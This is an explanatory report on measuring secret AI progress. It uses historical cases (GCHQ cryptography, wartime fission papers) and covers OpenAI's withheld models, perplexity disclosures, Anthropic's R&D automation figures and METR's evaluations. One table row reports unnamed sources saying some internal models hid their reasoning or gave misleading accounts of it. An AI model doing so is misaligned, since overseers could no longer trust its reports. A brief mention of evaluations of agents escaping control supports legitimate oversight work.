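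All these comparisons measure the lag from when a closed model reaches the public or an outside tester. Companies may have had the capability for months by then, and Epoch AI notes that they don't always release their best models. The time from discovery to publication is therefore longer than the lags in the table. No lag can be measured for a capability that a company never shows, because outsiders have nothing to match.

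### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Researchers at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ developed public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. Before then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. With public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message using the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. James Ellis argued in 1970 that this was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson worked out a related way to agree on a key in 1974. GCHQ kept all three results secret.

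In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published essentially Williamson's method in *New Directions in Cryptography* in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised essentially Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal until December 1997 that it had found both methods first. By then the advances had been in the literature for about twenty years, but anyone relying on it would have dated them several years too late and credited the wrong people with discovering them first.

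Nothing in the literature pointed to the earlier work. Nobody was publishing on public-key cryptography before 1970, so there was no drop in papers to notice. A search for topics that companies have stopped writing about may likewise miss an entirely new method invented by a frontier developer.

But GCHQ is a poor guide to how long AI advances stay secret. It sold no product that revealed the capability, so the American researchers didn't know that anyone had already solved the problem. OpenAI, by contrast, announced that reasoning models worked and named the type of training. AI companies also have many well-funded rivals trying similar ideas, which should shorten the lag. On the other hand, a mathematician could test Cocks's idea with very little equipment, while an academic who guesses how a frontier company trained its model may not be able to afford the experiment to confirm it.

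### The silence on nuclear fission

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first chemical evidence of nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists published about a hundred papers on the subject within a year. In 1940, American physicists began to withhold papers that might help Germany build a bomb, under a voluntary scheme that Gregory Breit organised with journal editors. This left a visible gap in the literature.

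In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own, and Flyorov expected a response from abroad. Early in 1942 he looked for one in foreign journals at a library in Voronezh. He found none, and almost nothing else on fission, even from leading physicists who had recently been working on it. He concluded that the Americans had a secret programme, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research, so his letter wasn't the government's only evidence.

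Flyorov could draw this conclusion because he knew the field's earlier papers and the people who had written them. He would have learned much less from the total number of physics papers, because many physicists had stopped publishing to work on radar or other military projects. He still couldn't infer from the absence of fission papers which bomb designs the Americans were considering or how far they had got.

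Some of the missing papers came out later with their original dates. In January 1941, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent *Physical Review* a report on the element later named plutonium. The journal printed it in 1946 with the date it had received the manuscript, so historians can date the discovery correctly. AI companies don't usually deposit dated manuscripts with a journal, so later readers may have to rely on the companies' own claims about when they made a discovery.

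Flyorov's method of inferring secret research from missing papers would work less well on AI companies. The wartime physicists withheld most work on one well-defined subject at about the same time, whereas AI companies still publish hundreds of papers on related topics and decide separately what to keep back. An analyst could track well-known researchers who stop writing about a topic such as the initial training of language models after joining a frontier developer, but some of them will have stopped because they changed subject, became managers or lost interest in publishing. Flyorov also only needed to show that secret research existed, which AI companies already admit.

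## Unreleased models and the companies' own measurements

Estimates based on efficiency and replication both start with a model that outsiders can test. When a company trains a model and uses it only internally, outsiders have no paper to count or product to examine. They depend on what the company discloses, what its employees tell journalists, and what independent evaluators learn if the company gives them access.

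### Models held back from release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it over safety concerns. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that in a statement on 18 November, OpenAI listed the model among those it had held back because it needed more time. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 uses an advance first made in GPT-6.1, anyone who dates OpenAI's progress by its releases will date that advance too late.

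A growing delay between training and release makes progress look slower than it is, just as a growing replication lag does. If a company stopped releasing its best models, its progress would appear to stop.

On 24 November, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Some wanted to stop training new ones. Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions but, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* points out, didn't name them. Neither company had announced that it would stop releasing models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

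METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found firmer evidence that unreleased models exist when it examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, and another that had remained unreleased since 2022.

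| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, in a public statement |
| Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October | METR, from internal data |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones | Axios's unnamed sources |
| Some internal models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it | Axios's unnamed sources |
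| Staff are debating whether to keep future models internal | Axios's unnamed sources |

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that one of its unreleased internal models had written. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the resulting manuscripts fell into 372 families. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. It did not disclose the model or the prompts.

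Counting these manuscripts as papers would greatly increase OpenAI's total. Strauss and colleagues found 64 generative AI papers from the company over a little more than five years, and OpenAI released about 11 times as many manuscripts in one day. There are 722 manuscripts, or 372 if each family is counted once, but none describes an AI method well enough for someone else to repeat it.

A count of AI papers, by contrast, would probably leave out most of the manuscripts, because they are about mathematics and programs like the one behind Stanford's AI Index sort papers by topic. The total would hardly change, although the manuscripts exist only because of an advance in AI.

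Counts of mathematics papers were already becoming harder to interpret. Monthly submissions to arXiv's combinatorics section rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, according to an August note from METR, which warns that submissions aren't a measure of discoveries. OpenAI's release was nearly as large as the section's July total, and how much it added to mathematics depends on how many of the results are correct and interesting.

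Correctness is easier to establish in mathematics than in most fields. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The three withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate, because mathematicians can't read that many manuscripts in a day. A successful Lean check shows that the formal statement is true, but not how OpenAI trained the model that found the proof.

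OpenAI had done this on a smaller scale before. In May, an internal model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said that outside mathematicians had checked the proof and written a companion paper explaining it. Readers therefore got a careful account of the argument, but they learned little about the model except that it was a general-purpose reasoning system, not one built for mathematics.

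OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in the summer with results from an early version of Astra. Willison (2026) noted that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but hadn't said how many others it had tried without success. The October release did give the number of problems attempted. If each family of manuscripts answered one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. That rate depends on how hard the problems were, and it doesn't show which changes to the model made the results possible.

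In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had developed with an unreleased research version of Anthropic's Claude. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, said they had formally verified the proof, which is a strong independent check. Still, a historian who had only the proof could establish that the model was very good at mathematics by that date, but not when or how it became so.

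### What Pachocki disclosed about pretraining

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a more direct measure of internal progress on 22 November. His OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives figures for how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the initial stage of training. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, frontier companies usually guard such numbers as trade secrets. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing them helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs that concern.

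The measure is log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss in the GPT-4 report:

L = −(1 ÷ n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the test and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower L means better predictions. The percentages below are e^(−L), a kind of average (the geometric mean) of the probabilities given to the correct tokens, which is easier to picture than L. They assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

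| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model behind the mathematics results | About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems |
| Expected next range | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown new capabilities |

The drop in perplexity from GPT-4 to the model behind the mathematics results is nearly twice as large as the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and most of it came recently. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, then a large improvement up to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. Nobody outside the company could have measured that last improvement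 from a product.

Pachocki's essay doesn't show how much of the improvement came from unpublished methods. In a footnote, he attributes the steep gains of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI automating the work. He doesn't separate the effect of the research from that of the compute, and he gives no figures for training compute.

The GPT-4 report relates loss (L) to compute (C) with the curve L = aC^b + c, where c is a floor, the loss that no amount of compute could remove. The compute needed to lower the loss depends heavily on c. If b were −0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 with unchanged methods would take about six times as much compute with c at zero and about 95 times as much with c at 0.5. Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is, and outsiders have no compute figure to compare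 with either estimate.

The figures also leave out some advances. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI introduced o1 during the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so someone relying on this measure alone would miss that advance.

Nor can most outsiders repeat the measurement, because the test text is OpenAI's own internal code. Microsoft could, with OpenAI's permission. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same text, close to the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so the scores are directly comparable. For companies that use different ones, Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte:

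bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing the total loss by the length of the text gives a measure that doesn't depend on how a company splits the text into tokens. Differences between tokenizers may affect OpenAI's chart. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and thezvi relays a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If the newer tokenizer packed more code into each token, each token would be harder to predict, and the chart would understate progress across the change. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts, though he notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small.

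PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. Pachocki's figures are still good evidence that OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about how many discoveries were responsible or how valuable those discoveries were.

### How much of its own research Claude leads

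Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. When Anthropic published these figures in September, it also said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If those models tend to overestimate AI's contribution, every month's figure will be too high. A constant bias couldn't easily turn a flat trend into a rise from under 1% to 26%, but a change in the rating models or in how employees recorded their work might. Outsiders would need a sample of the tasks with human ratings to check for these errors.

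A large rise in the index could also reflect a modest gain in speed. If the 26% refers to working time, and Claude finishes its share instantly while the rest continues at the old pace, the research would take 74% as long as before and go 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because Claude takes time, or larger, because it also helps with work that people lead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that Claude could carry out a well-specified experiment as well as a skilled person but was much worse at choosing goals, which is a reason to expect people to keep leading much of the research.

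In its own estimate, published on 5 November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

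That estimate doesn't flatly contradict what Anthropic said in September, because the interval includes values below two and METR had data from newer models. But METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

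Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR explained that its own estimate was higher because it included models that had not yet been released. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Including the internal models makes that interpretation much harder to defend. Still, 1.7 is well inside METR's interval, so the difference between the two estimates could be noise.

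METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. People at Anthropic told METR that they mainly used models as assistants. This fits the simple calculation above, in which work that Claude led on its own would probably not have been enough to double the pace.

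Employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had spent little effort on them and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. The benchmark results also have weaknesses. They cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period that METR used for comparison.

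Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He came close to admitting that Anthropic has unpublished knowledge its rivals would find useful. The company was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to seem to have valuable secrets, but it is unlikely to have invented them because METR had access to the data.

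### Why the public record looks slower

If AI is speeding up AI research, some sign of it might be visible in public. For its August note, METR collected records of discoveries in several fields and looked for a change in their rate around January 2026. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed nine in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, though METR found this harder to measure.

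METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic optimisation:

| Record | What it measures | Recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model to a set loss | Regular improvements since September 2025, five of them credited to AI |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy | An AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23% |
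| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program | About 50 rating points a year, with no sign of a faster rate |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial optimisation program | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best solutions to a library of optimisation problems | Largest waves in 2019 and 2020 |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed sample of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
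| Matrix multiplication | Theoretical limit on the operations needed | Tiny improvements since 2010, all by people |

AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain. Several of the records also change too rarely to show an acceleration within a few months. Gurobi, for example, had no 2026 result yet.

The simplest explanation is that AI hadn't made much difference to optimisation. Anyone can enter the nanoGPT competition, and people have used a great deal of computation trying to win it with language models. Jerry Tworek, whom METR quotes, took the lack of results as reassuring. Secrecy also can't explain most of the table. A frontier developer has little reason to hide a better chess program, and the commercial reasons for keeping a training method secret don't apply to a theorem about matrix multiplication.

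But only nanoGPT closely resembles what frontier developers do, and they would keep that kind of research to themselves. A company can use a cheaper training method without telling anyone, whereas it has to report a vulnerability in someone else's software before the owner can fix it. METR suggests that AI companies may be making such training discoveries at an increasing rate without disclosing them.

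METR's note also reports that Anthropic limited how much its public Fable 5 model would help with developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining systems. Outsiders using that model to improve a training method therefore had a weaker tool than Anthropic's own researchers, even if the underlying model was the same.

The companies sometimes announce internal gains. Google DeepMind said its AlphaEvolve system made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped improve the efficiency of its text generation by more than 15%. These examples show that AI can improve the companies' own software, but neither gain is large enough to account for a doubling in the pace of progress.

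Progress in chess engines and general optimisation probably hadn't accelerated much by August, as the public record suggests. For the training of frontier models, METR's later work at Anthropic makes unpublished progress the better explanation. METR found that capabilities were improving faster and that compute growth couldn't account for the speed-up, and Anthropic refused to reveal the causes. However, this evidence comes from a single company, and a general speed-up in capabilities isn't a count of new algorithms.

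### What outside evaluators may publish

An evaluator can see much more than a reader of technical reports. Anthropic gave METR training data, compute figures, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, but AI companies give it free access to their models. McCandlish said METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions.

Publishing the reasons for those conclusions was harder. According to a German translation of METR's redaction statement in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, say whether Anthropic had removed anything, and say whether its findings depended on what was missing. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

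These terms prevent a company from removing evidence without readers knowing, but they don't let anyone else check the estimate. For example, another researcher couldn't recalculate the acceleration after excluding a doubtful model, or test whether one unusual training run accounted for most of it. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Some evaluations have been less heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The report examined whether agents might escape control, which an evaluator can discuss without explaining how to train a better model. Evidence about what makes research faster, by contrast,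 may itself be a trade secret.

Evaluators can also be useful when they disagree with a company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge such effects. Anthropic requested no specific redactions that METR had to comment on, but METR noted in an updated version of the review that Anthropic's case relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

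Full access wouldn't have settled everything either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence from the autumn had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The people with the best view of Anthropic's unpublished research could say only that its progress had probably accelerated by a factor between 1.3 and 3.
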